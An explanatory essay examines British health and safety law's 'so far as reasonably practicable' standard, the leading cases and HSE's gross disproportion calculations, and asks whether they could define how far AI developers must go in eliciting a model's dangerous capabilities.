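# "So far as reasonably practicable" and the gross disproportion test as a limit on AI capability testing

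## What do "so far as reasonably practicable" and "capability elicitation" mean?

"So far as is reasonably practicable", usually shortened to SFAIRP, sets the standard for most general duties in British health and safety law. An employer under such a duty does not have to remove every danger, but must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires (together, the "sacrifice") are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

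In AI testing, capability elicitation means getting a model to do the most it can, through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Developers do this mainly to learn whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm.

The proposal is to use the legal phrase to limit capability elicitation. A developer could stop looking for hidden capabilities once the cost of further searching would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it might reveal. Parliament did not write the phrase with AI in mind, and whether the existing legislation applies to AI developers is a separate question.

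### The general duties in the 1974 Act

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places two broad duties on employers. Under section 2, they must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of their own employees. The section lists what this includes: safe plant and systems of work, safe handling and storage of substances, information and training, a workplace with safe ways in and out, and a decent working environment. Each item in the list repeats the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable".

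Section 3 requires employers to run their undertaking (the Act's word for a business or other activity) so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people they don't employ to risks to their health or safety. These people include pedestrians walking under a scaffold and families living beside a chemical works. The self-employed have a similar duty, but since 2015 only if their undertaking is of a kind that regulations prescribe. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, calls the scope of section 3 "very broad" and has a separate policy to guide enforcing authorities on when to use it. Section 3 is a more natural basis for applying the Act's reasoning to AI than the duty to employees, because most of the people a dangerous model might hurt would never have worked for its developer.

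An employer can break section 3 by exposing people to risk, even if nobody is injured. In 1993, in a case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal decided that "risk" in this section means the possibility of danger, not only actual danger. However, Lord Hope said in *R v Chargot* (2008) that the legislation is directed at material risks, which a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, and not at "trivial or fanciful" ones.

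Some duties in the Act are not qualified by the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". For example, outside some prescribed cases, an employer must write a safety policy, keep it up to date, and consult the workforce's safety representatives. The phrase limits how far an employer must go to make people safe, but does not generally excuse an employer from completing safety paperwork.

The person or company that owes a duty is the duty holder. A digest of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the leading case on the phrase, quotes the House of Lords in a later case, *Austin Rover* (1990), as saying that sections 2 and 3 put their duties on a single person. Section 4 also places duties on people who control premises where others work. Hiring a contractor does not necessarily shift the responsibility. Under the Factories Act 1961, an older statute with the same qualifying words, the employer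 stayed responsible for achieving safety whoever did the work. HSE tells its inspectors to ignore whether a particular duty holder can afford a measure, so that small and large firms face the same standard.

### How strict the words are

British safety statutes also use "practicable" on its own, which is a stricter standard than "reasonably practicable". A 2010 digest of *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd*, a 1953 Court of Appeal decision about dust and fumes, explains "practicable" as a test of current knowledge and invention. The employer had installed an extractor as soon as anyone thought of it, and the court did not hold the employer liable for the time before, because a measure is practicable only once people in the field know of it. According to the digest, the employer must then adopt the measure, however expensive or inconvenient.

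"Reasonably practicable" is a less demanding standard than "practicable". In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a miner was killed by a roof fall caused by slickenside, a rare geological condition that nobody at the time could detect before the rock fell. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof in the mine, and that "reasonably practicable" meant the same as "practicable". The House of Lords rejected the argument. Lord Reid said that an employer must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable".

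The gap between "reasonably practicable" and ordinary reasonable care is harder to measure. Reasonable care is the standard of negligence, the judge-made law under which an injured person sues for damages. In 2009 the Court of Appeal treated the statutory standard, "reasonably practicable", as much stricter. Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, attributed this to the court's ruling that the employer carries the burden of proof and has to show that the sacrifice substantially outweighs the risk. The case concerned noise of between 85 and 90 decibels in the knitting factories of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. The judges held average employers liable in negligence from January 1988 and better-informed ones from late 1983, but under the statute they held employers liable from January 1978.

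Two years later the UK Supreme Court overturned that decision by three to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). The majority held that the statutory duty was in this respect no more stringent than negligence, and used similar dates of liability for both kinds of claim. They moved the date to January 1990 for average employers and to the start of 1985 for those who had understood the risk early. The two dissenting judges would have kept 1978. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, wrote that the criteria for reasonable practicability must "very largely reflect" those for the ordinary duty of care. If he is right, the only remaining differences are the reversed burden of proof and the possibility of criminal liability, according to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*.

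*Baker* is weaker authority on the 1974 Act than it may look. The court was interpreting section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, and Lord Mance accepted that he did not strictly need to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant, given what he had already decided about "safe". It is settled that "practicable" is stricter than "reasonably practicable". "Reasonably practicable" is in turn at least as strict as reasonable care and puts the burden of proof on the employer, but how much stricter than reasonable care it is remains uncertain. That depends largely on whether the law requires a "gross disproportion" between sacrifice and risk, as the Court of Appeal said in *Edwards* in 1949.

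To illustrate, suppose each standard governed AI testing. A duty to do what is practicable would require a developer to try every known elicitation method, regardless of cost. Under a duty of reasonable care, someone harmed by the model would have to prove that a careful developer would have tested more. A duty to do what is reasonably practicable would let the developer omit some methods, but the developer would have to justify omitting them.

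### SFAIRP and ALARP

Engineers and regulators more often say ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The two abbreviations differ mainly in grammar, since SFAIRP qualifies a duty and ALARP describes the level of risk that should remain once the duty holder has fulfilled it. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, they "mean essentially the same thing", and only drafters of formal legal documents need to use the statute's wording. *Ways of Working* (2025), UK government guidance that the nuclear regulators and industry helped to prepare, also treats the terms as interchangeable for practical purposes.

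HSE presumes that the duty holder will adopt a precaution unless the duty holder can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Its guide gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would plainly be proportionate. Most real decisions lie between these extremes, and HSE has no formula for them. It also warns its staff not to assume that a risk has been eliminated once it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Some accidents will happen even when employers have done everything the law requires. This is the regulator's view of the law, and HSE acknowledges that the courts have the final say.

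The same guide distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, including a property of a substance. A risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. By analogy, elicitation is mostly a search for hazards, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems. The risk from that ability would depend on who can use the model, for what, and behind which safeguards.

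### Capability elicitation, with an example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, and has a hundred test problems of rising difficulty. In this invented example, the developer first gives the model each problem as a plain question and accepts one answer, and the model solves 15. The developer then lets the same model run code, read the error messages and try each problem twenty times, and it solves 40. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on a few hundred worked solutions to other problems of the same kind, and it solves 60.

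The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do when somebody elicits it better. Measured from the plain question, the gap here is at least 45 problems. It could be larger, because 60 is only the best score so far and a more skilful tester might reach 75. The score of 60 may partly reflect new ability, since the last step, fine-tuning, changes the model and may have taught it something it could not do before. This is more likely the more training is used. But if outsiders will also be able to fine-tune the model, 60 is the relevant score for judging the harm they could do with it, whether or not fine-tuning counts as elicitation.

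Real testing shows the same pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge answers from a language model, cites several earlier papers in which fine-tuning, or techniques applied while the model is running, drew out more than direct questions did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, cites two evaluation organisations. Apollo Research observed that models which fail without tools or worked examples often succeed under better elicitation, and METR found that on some tasks the choice of elicitation made more difference than the choice of model version. The audit concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about a "testing configuration".

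Even the answer format can decide a test's result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first found that fine-tuning lowered models' scores on commonsense questions by 3.0 percentage points, with a loss in all twelve fine-tuned versions. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked only for the letter of the right answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. The letter-only format was not always better, however. On logic questions it lowered the original model's score to 29.6 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

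A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability, much weaker than a high score is of ability. A model that solves a hard problem has the ability, unless it got lucky or had seen the answer, but a model that fails may lack the skill or may have had the wrong prompt, no tools or too little time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) so accepts a weakness as real only if the model fails consistently across problems of similar structure. This is a sensible filter against chance, but if the same poor prompt was used each time, it may have caused all the failures.

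A test that finds nothing can be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Suppose a developer puts the chance that the model has the skill at 30 per cent, and plain questions would reveal it, if present, four times in ten (these numbers are also invented). If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the skill is still 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7), or about 20 per cent. With a test that would reveal the skill nine times in ten, the same result would lower the chance to about 4 per cent. But developers seldom know how likely their test was to reveal the skill.

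### Why a test is an awkward kind of precaution

Elicitation has no natural end. The developer in the example could go on to make two hundred attempts per problem, write new tools, collect a larger set of worked solutions, or combine all of these. Other people may invent better methods after the model is on the market. No test result can show that the search is complete, so the developer needs a reason from outside the testing to stop. SFAIRP is attractive because it already supplies such a reason in other industries, where nobody can eliminate all risk either.

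Weighing risk against sacrifice suits capability testing imperfectly, though, because it assumes that one can say roughly how much risk a measure removes. A guard rail on a platform makes a fall less likely as soon as the employer fits it. A test only provides information, so its effect on risk depends on what it finds and what people then do about it. It protects nobody if the developer would release the model with the same safeguards whatever the result, but it may be worth a great deal if a bad result would lead the developer to hold the model back.

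New knowledge about a hazard can also change what the duty requires. HSE's policy is to press for stronger controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly more dangerous than previously thought, and to accept weaker ones when the evidence shows it is less dangerous. A developer who tests more thoroughly may therefore have to spend more on safeguards as well as on testing, which discourages thorough testing.

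Regulators have touched on the question of when to stop gathering evidence, at least for nuclear sites. *Ways of Working* says the effort spent deciding whether a risk is ALARP should be proportionate to "the risk identified". This works for a nuclear plant with decades of operating records, but the risk identified in a new AI model depends on the elicitation done so far. A developer who has done little elicitation will have identified only a small risk, and could then cite that as a reason to stop.

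## What did the courts decide, and is gross disproportion the law?

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, relied on the cost of a precaution as a defence but had never assessed that cost. It lost, and the gross disproportion test comes from one of the judgments. The House of Lords described the weighing of risk and sacrifice differently in 1954, and a Supreme Court judge criticised a similar formula in 2011. HSE still works on the basis that the sacrifice must be grossly disproportionate to the risk, but the highest court has never decided whether the 1974 Act requires this.

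### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from the side and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board. According to an online account of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the wall was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. The fall came from a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery material that does not bind to what surrounds it. This one was a fossilised tree.

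Section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave the owner an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)*, a case summary, reads this duty together with section 102(8), which let an owner escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. In *Edwards*, the side of the road had fallen, so it had not been secure, and the Board had to prove this defence.

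The Board argued that the walls had been strong and firm, with no sign of a hidden defect. It also argued that if the law required supports here, it would require them in every other roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The court did not accept this, because only the roads that needed support had to have it, so the cost of supporting every road was the wrong figure to weigh against the risk. The Board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support this particular road. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, so it was hard to call them an extravagance.

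Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner, here the Board, has to make a "computation" before any accident, weighing the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner is excused if it shows a "gross disproportion" between them, the risk being "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

It is less clear whether an owner who never made the computation must always lose. Such an owner might still prove at trial that the precaution would have been very expensive and prevented almost no harm. Asquith's remark about timing counts against that owner, but the court did not have to decide this, because the Board had neither an earlier assessment nor good evidence at trial. Asquith acknowledged that the evidence about risk and sacrifice was insufficient. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*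 (Elliott and Appleby) therefore concludes that the court never used the gross disproportion test to decide the case.

An AI developer would be repeating the Board's argument if it objected to the cost of trying every elicitation method on every model but had not asked what one method would cost on the model in question. The developer could not plead its own finances either. HSE does not consider what a duty holder can afford, and the Court of Appeal took the same view in *R v Howe and Son (Engineers) Ltd* (1999), a sentencing case.

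### Marshall v Gotham and the problem of hidden defects

*Marshall v Gotham* (1954) also concerned a fatal fall of rock, but this time the mine owner won. Marl, a soft, clay-like rock, fell from the roof of a gypsum mine because of slickenside, a condition that nobody knew how to detect in advance. According to ICLR's report of the Court of Appeal case, *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), the mine had a system of tapping the roof to find loose rock but did not use props. Regulations from 1938 required the owner to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable.

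Lord Reid gave four reasons for excusing the owner, which the UK Supreme Court later set out in *Baker*. The danger was very rare. Propping would have taken considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. The props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they would have given the miners a false sense of security. The last two reasons apply readily to capability tests, since a weak test detects few of the abilities it is meant to detect, and a clean result may persuade people that the model is safe.

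Lord Oaksey relied on Lord Justice Jenkins's reasoning in the Court of Appeal. Jenkins imagined that the best mining engineers in the country had assured an owner that a roof was secure without props. On the claimant's argument, the owner would still have to install supports that everyone thought useless, and would be liable if the roof unexpectedly fell. Jenkins rejected this, saying that an owner need do only what appears necessary and sufficient on the best assessment that can be made just before the accident. This does not protect an owner who makes a careless assessment, because the standard is the best assessment anyone could have made, whatever the owner believed.

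Both falls therefore came from defects that inspection was unlikely to reveal, though the evidence is firmer for *Marshall*. In *Edwards*, the case summary calls the defect latent, and the claim that nothing had indicated it comes from the Board's own argument. Still, the results do not seem to differ because one owner could have seen the defect and the other could not.

The two cases came out differently mostly because of what each owner could prove. In *Marshall* the judges had reasons to think that props would have cost a good deal and achieved little against a rare danger. The Board in *Edwards* had not considered the question, could not supply the figures, and was already using supports in most of its roads. It would probably have lost under a milder test too, because without evidence of the risk and the cost it could not show any disproportion.

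The two cases also show why "nobody could have found it" is an incomplete defence. A prop holds up bad rock whether or not anyone knows the rock is bad, so an owner who cannot find a particular defect must still consider precautions that work without finding it, provided the type of defect is known. Lord Tucker similarly said in *Marshall* that a "secure" roof need not withstand an earthquake or an atom bomb, but must be secure against all the known geological hazards of mining. The judges then asked whether the precautions against one of those hazards were reasonable.

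By analogy, a developer might show that no affordable test would have revealed a model's ability to attack computer systems. That would justify not testing for that ability, but it would not by itself justify releasing the model without restricting who can use it or monitoring for misuse, because those precautions may work even if the developer never discovers the ability.

### Who has to prove what

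Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than was done. This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the offence. Within a year of the Act, an MP asked the government to reverse the rule, but Harold Walker, the minister who answered, refused. He said that the section was meant to put the burden of proof "beyond doubt", and that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. Like Asquith, he expected the duty holder to have considered this beforehand.

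*R v Chargot* (2008) is the leading case on what the prosecution must prove first. The prosecution has to show only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury. It does not have to identify and prove specific breaches by the employer, according to *Defence of reasonable practicability*, a digest of the rule from Liability Risk and Insurance. Once the prosecution has shown the risk, the employer has to establish the defence of reasonable practicability.

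Lord Hope limited this rule by requiring a material risk, and added that the law does not aim to create an environment that is "entirely risk free". All the other judges agreed with him. The judges gave no guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means, as Elliott and Appleby complain, so the case settles who must prove the defence but not how large the disproportion has to be.

If a court ever applied section 3 to the release of an AI model, the prosecution would have to prove that the release exposed people to a material risk, but would not have to name the test the developer should have run. The developer would then have to show why further precautions were not reasonably practicable. A record of which tests it considered and why it rejected them would be useful evidence, and the Coal Board had no such record.

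### The challenge in the European Court of Justice

The European Commission thought British law was too lenient on employers. The EU's Framework Directive of 1989 required employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the Commission argued that the Directive called for strict liability, under which an employer can be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution. The European Court of Justice rejected the Commission's case in 2007, and member states could go on using SFAIRP clauses (McDonald, 2007, *Being reasonable*).

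ETUI-REHS, a European trade-union research institute, accused the UK of playing on words. Its more substantial objection was that an SFAIRP clause leaves the courts to decide how far an employer's duty extends, and that several decisions of the highest courts had departed significantly from the Directive. The objection is fair as a description of British law, since Parliament did not define the phrase in the 1974 Act and the courts have had to decide what it means.

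Employers had won the European case, but McDonald thought it might still make the British test tougher. He saw it as persuasive precedent for treating reasonable practicability as a question of technical feasibility alone. Cost would then no longer count, and "reasonably practicable" would come close to the stricter word "practicable". The Supreme Court did not adopt that reading in *Baker* four years later, when Lord Mance described the test as a balance between the risk and the proportionality of the steps against it. The European case confirmed that the UK could keep its qualification but did not settle how much weight cost should have.

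### Is "gross" part of the test?

Suppose another round of testing would cost a developer £3 million and reduce the expected harm by an amount worth £2 million. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would let the developer omit it. If the cost must be "grossly" disproportionate to justify omitting the testing, the developer would probably have to do it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. If the cost need only be "disproportionate", it is unclear whether the developer would have to do it.

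In *Marshall*, Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were "disproportionate" to the risk. None of the five judges spoke of gross disproportion, according to Elliott and Appleby, although two referred to Asquith's judgment. Three preferred an older House of Lords decision, *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp* (1938). There, a dangerous machine had been exposed for only a few minutes during a repair, in a part of the mine where hardly anyone but the repairing engineer was likely to touch it. Lord Atkin did not think it had been reasonably practicable to avoid the exposure.

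Lord Keith went further in *Marshall*. He doubted that the ratio between risk and sacrifice could settle the matter alone, and said there was "no general rule or test" that one could safely rely on to measure the duty. His objection would still apply if the test required only disproportion rather than gross disproportion, because he objected to deciding the question by a ratio at all. Lord Reid's point about a false sense of security illustrates the difficulty. The precaution itself might cause that harm, which is neither the risk to be averted nor a sacrifice of money, time or trouble.

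Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, argue that "gross" has no basis in law. They point out that *Edwards* was a civil claim for compensation, that it came 25 years before the 1974 Act, and that the court lacked the evidence to apply its own formula. They also think the court set a high bar because section 49 of the 1911 Act was unconditional and the judges were reluctant to weaken it. According to CASCAIDr, however, the excuse came from section 102(8) of the same Act. If so, this last argument is doubtful, because Parliament itself had provided the excuse and the judges had less reason to set a high bar for it.

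They also argue that a crime should require a more serious lapse than a civil claim. They start from the value of preventing a fatality, then £1.5 million, which is the sum government economists use for the benefit of avoiding one death. They suggest keeping this figure for civil liability and using about £0.5 million for criminal guilt. An employer who refused to spend £1 million per death avoided might then have to pay compensation, but would not be guilty of a crime.

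The principle is attractive but hard to reconcile with section 40. Elliott and Appleby derive the lower figure from the rule that the prosecution must prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. But section 40 puts the burden of proof on reasonable practicability on the employer, as they say earlier in the article. Uncertainty about what a precaution would cost or achieve therefore tends to hurt the employer's case, and does not justify a lower threshold.

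English negligence law, which is separate from the 1974 Act, also supports some bias towards safety. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that when English judges balance costs against benefits in negligence cases, they often require a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately, not just marginally, greater than its benefits. It would be odd if the criminal statute, which also puts the burden of proof on the employer, required less. So even without the word "gross", an employer would probably have to show that a precaution's costs were more than slightly greater than its benefits. This helps to explain why the argument over the word has lasted so long even though few cases have depended on it.

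### What the Supreme Court said in Baker

Critics of the test usually cite Lord Mance's paragraph 84 in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had held that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh the desirability of a precaution. She took this from remarks in two cases older than *Marshall*. Lord Mance called her standard an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, which in his view required the employer simply to show that he had done all that was reasonably practicable.

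He was therefore criticising the word "substantial", and "gross" does not appear in the paragraph. But a judge who thought "substantial" added too much to the statute is unlikely to have accepted "gross". His practical concern was that Smith's approach as a whole would oblige an employer to deal with any risk that was more than trivial unless the trouble and cost were prohibitive, even where responsible employers of the time saw no need to act.

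Commentators have made the remark sound more authoritative than it is. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, attributes it to "the Court" and treats it as a rejection of the gross disproportion test. Solicitors Journal likewise reported that, in the majority's view, there must be a disproportion but it need not be gross. The two dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, did use the language of gross disproportion.

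The majority did not need to decide whether Lord Mance's criticism was right, so how far the others in the majority shared it matters less than these accounts suggest. The employers won on the meaning of "safe", which Lord Mance and Lord Dyson judged by the knowledge and standards of the time. What an employer ought to have known is a separate question. Lord Mance's remarks on reasonable practicability were therefore not strictly necessary to the decision, and Lord Dyson, also in the majority, said that the question did not arise for him either. The majority was only three to two, so without Lord Dyson no majority can have based its decision on the size of the disproportion.

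In English law, lower courts do not have to follow a remark of this kind, although one from a Supreme Court judge carries weight. Asquith's formula has a similar weakness, because he stated it in a case where nobody had supplied the evidence to apply it. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, thought that *Baker* clarified the standard of care expected of employers. That may be true of noise in factories, but the decision made it less certain whether the disproportion must be "gross".

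### Later courts and the regulator

The courts have mostly avoided the question since. In *R v Tangerine Confectionery* and *Veolia* (2011), joined appeals by employers against convictions under the 1974 Act, the Court of Appeal said that what is reasonably practicable depends on all the circumstances, principally how foreseeable the risk of injury is, how grave the injury would be, and what the suggested precautions would involve. According to Elliott and Appleby, it accepted that *Baker* was relevant to sections 2 and 3, but mainly on whether a risk has to be foreseeable. It did not say how large the disproportion must be. The House of Lords had been similarly general in *Austin Rover* (1990). According to a digest of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, it named the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventing it as the relevant factors.

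*Edwards* nevertheless remains influential. The casebook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the older civil cases still shape how people understand the phrase, even though nobody can sue for damages for a breach of the 1974 Act's general duties. HSE relies on *Edwards* when it insists on gross disproportion. This is a regulator's policy with respectable judicial support, and a duty holder who ignores it risks enforcement. A defendant could still argue in court that the statute requires only a disproportion, and after *Baker* that argument would have some chance of success.

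In 2008 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee said that "so far as reasonably practicable" lacked clarity and recommended that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, review it. The government refused. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed secondary legislation that would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk.

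## How do regulators turn the test into a calculation?

To apply the gross disproportion test numerically, a duty holder estimates the money value of the harm a precaution would prevent, multiplies it by a "disproportion factor", and compares the result with the precaution's cost. HSE's rule of thumb is a factor of up to 3 for workers and between 2 and 10 for the public, but this is the regulator's policy, not law. HSE also limits what the calculation can justify, because it regards some risks as too high to allow whatever the activity's benefits, barring exceptional reasons.

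### The tolerability of risk framework

Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear stations. HSE did so in 1988, and revised the guidelines after public comment and Michael Barnes QC's inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. The revised version, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible, whereas people who accept a risk are content to leave it more or less as it is.

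HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. It set the limit for workers at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year, which was about the most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which was also about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This method assumes that workers in dangerous trades had accepted the risks of their jobs, which is doubtful where they had little choice of work.

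Barnes wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE read this as a condition for Hinkley Point and adopted it as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general. Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker on a site. HSE did not adopt this as a standard of tolerability, because the average depends on which workers the operator counts. Including temporary staff or people who never work with radiation would change the figure without making anyone safer.

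HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework from nuclear power to every risk under the 1974 Act. It divides risks into three bands, with these figures as guidelines:

| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
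| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

The upper limits seldom decide a case, because few industries come near them. In construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. Most decisions therefore concern the middle band, where the duty holder must show that the remaining risk is ALARP. The duty also applies in the lowest band. In 1992 HSE suggested that below 1 in a million it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that cost money. By 2001 it said that duty holders must still reduce such risks wherever reasonably practicable, although its inspectors would not usually press for more.

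An accident at an industrial plant could kill many neighbours at once even if the risk to each of them is small. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, which treats an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI developer would need a good argument for applying it to a model that somebody might misuse anywhere in the world.

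HSE wrote the framework to explain its own decisions and does not offer it as guidance for duty holders, though some industry bodies use it that way. HSE (2025) is reviewing the guidelines inspectors use to judge whether a risk is ALARP, and has moved the 2001 version to the National Archives. It is also republishing the framework as web pages, but does not intend to change the principles.

### The formula and its factor

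HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which it wrote for inspectors, gives the rule as a ratio. If the cost divided by the benefit is greater than the disproportion factor, the duty holder can treat the precaution as not worth taking. In symbols, the duty holder may omit it if

C > DF × B

where C is the net cost of the precaution, DF is the disproportion factor and B is the money value of the harm averted. For one type of accident, B is the reduction in its yearly frequency, multiplied by the number of years the precaution will last and by the value of the deaths and injuries each accident would cause.

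The cost of a precaution may include installation, training, maintenance and business lost while the plant is shut down to fit it. The duty holder has to subtract whatever the precaution saves, such as avoided damage to its own property, and may not count the price of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would do. It also may not count costs that fall on other people. By analogy, an AI developer that delayed a release for more testing could count its own lost revenue, but not the benefits its customers missed during the delay.

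The benefit is the harm avoided, which covers deaths, injuries and ill health among workers and the public and, where relevant, environmental damage, evacuation and the work of the emergency services. The disproportion factor multiplies this benefit, but not the savings that the duty holder subtracts from its costs. At a factor of 10, preventing £1 of injury counts as much as preventing £10 of damage to the company's own buildings.

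HSE puts a monetary value on deaths using the "value of preventing a fatality", which it set at about £1 million in 2001. HSE explains that this is equivalent to an average person paying about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10 for that reduction, they would spend £1 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The figure is not a price for any particular person's life. HSE doubles it for deaths from cancer because it believes people will pay more to avoid them. Industries have to keep such figures up to date, and UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) does this for pipeline operators.

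The usual disproportion factors also date from the Sizewell B inquiry. In its submission, HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its nuclear inspectors took these as their starting point, and its directorate for hazardous installations used similar figures. Choosing among them takes judgement in each case.

The judgments in *Edwards*, *Marshall* and *Baker* give no number either. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance even on which factors decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. A court could therefore reject a ratio of 3 or 10 as too low or too high.

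HSE raises the factor with the risk, citing a judge's remark that cost should carry less weight the greater the risk. But the benefit in the formula already grows with the risk that a precaution removes, so a higher factor counts the size of the risk a second time. Suppose two precautions each prevent an expected 0.01 deaths, worth £13,368 at HSE's 2003 value. The spending limit is about £27,000 for the one that protects people at low risk, where the factor is 2, and about £134,000 for the one that protects people at high risk, where the factor is 10.

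The higher factor is easiest to defend on grounds of fairness. People who already bear a heavy risk for everyone else's benefit have a claim to protection that a total of expected deaths does not reflect. HSE accepts this kind of claim elsewhere in the framework, since its upper limits protect each individual regardless of the total benefit. But money spent at a ratio of 10 to 1 might have prevented more deaths somewhere else.

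### A chemical plant explosion, line by line

In the example that HSE gives inspectors, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to remove the risk altogether, and uses its 2003 values:

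| Harm | Number of people | Value per person | Value × number × 1/100,000 × 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The total looks small because the explosion is so unlikely. Its casualties alone would be valued at about £37 million, but the chance of it happening during the plant's 25-year life is only about 1 in 4,000. The £9,283 covers that whole period, or about £370 a year.

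HSE then applies the factor. It considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, and multiplies by 10 because the consequences would be so severe, which gives a spending limit of about £93,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it. The choice matters a great deal:

| Disproportion factor | Spending limit |
|---|---|
| 1 (a plain comparison of costs and benefits) | £9,283 |
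| 2 | £18,566 |
| 3 | £27,849 |
| 10 | £92,830 |

If a new pressure-relief system costing £50,000 removed the whole risk, it would be reasonably practicable at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 3. If it only halved the frequency of explosions, the limit at a factor of 10 would fall to about £46,000 and the company could leave the system out.

The example omits property damage, which could change the answer. Suppose the explosion would also destroy £40 million of the company's own plant. Preventing it would save the company an average of £10,000 over 25 years, more than the value of all the casualties before multiplying by the disproportion factor. The company would subtract this saving from the cost of the precaution, so it might have to install one costing up to about £103,000.

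Discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits further in the future, has a smaller effect. The checklist caps the rate at 1.5 per cent a year for safety benefits and requires at least 3.5 per cent for future costs. HSE justifies the difference on the grounds that people value safety more as they grow richer, which offsets part of the discount. At 1.5 per cent, the £9,283 falls to about £7,700.

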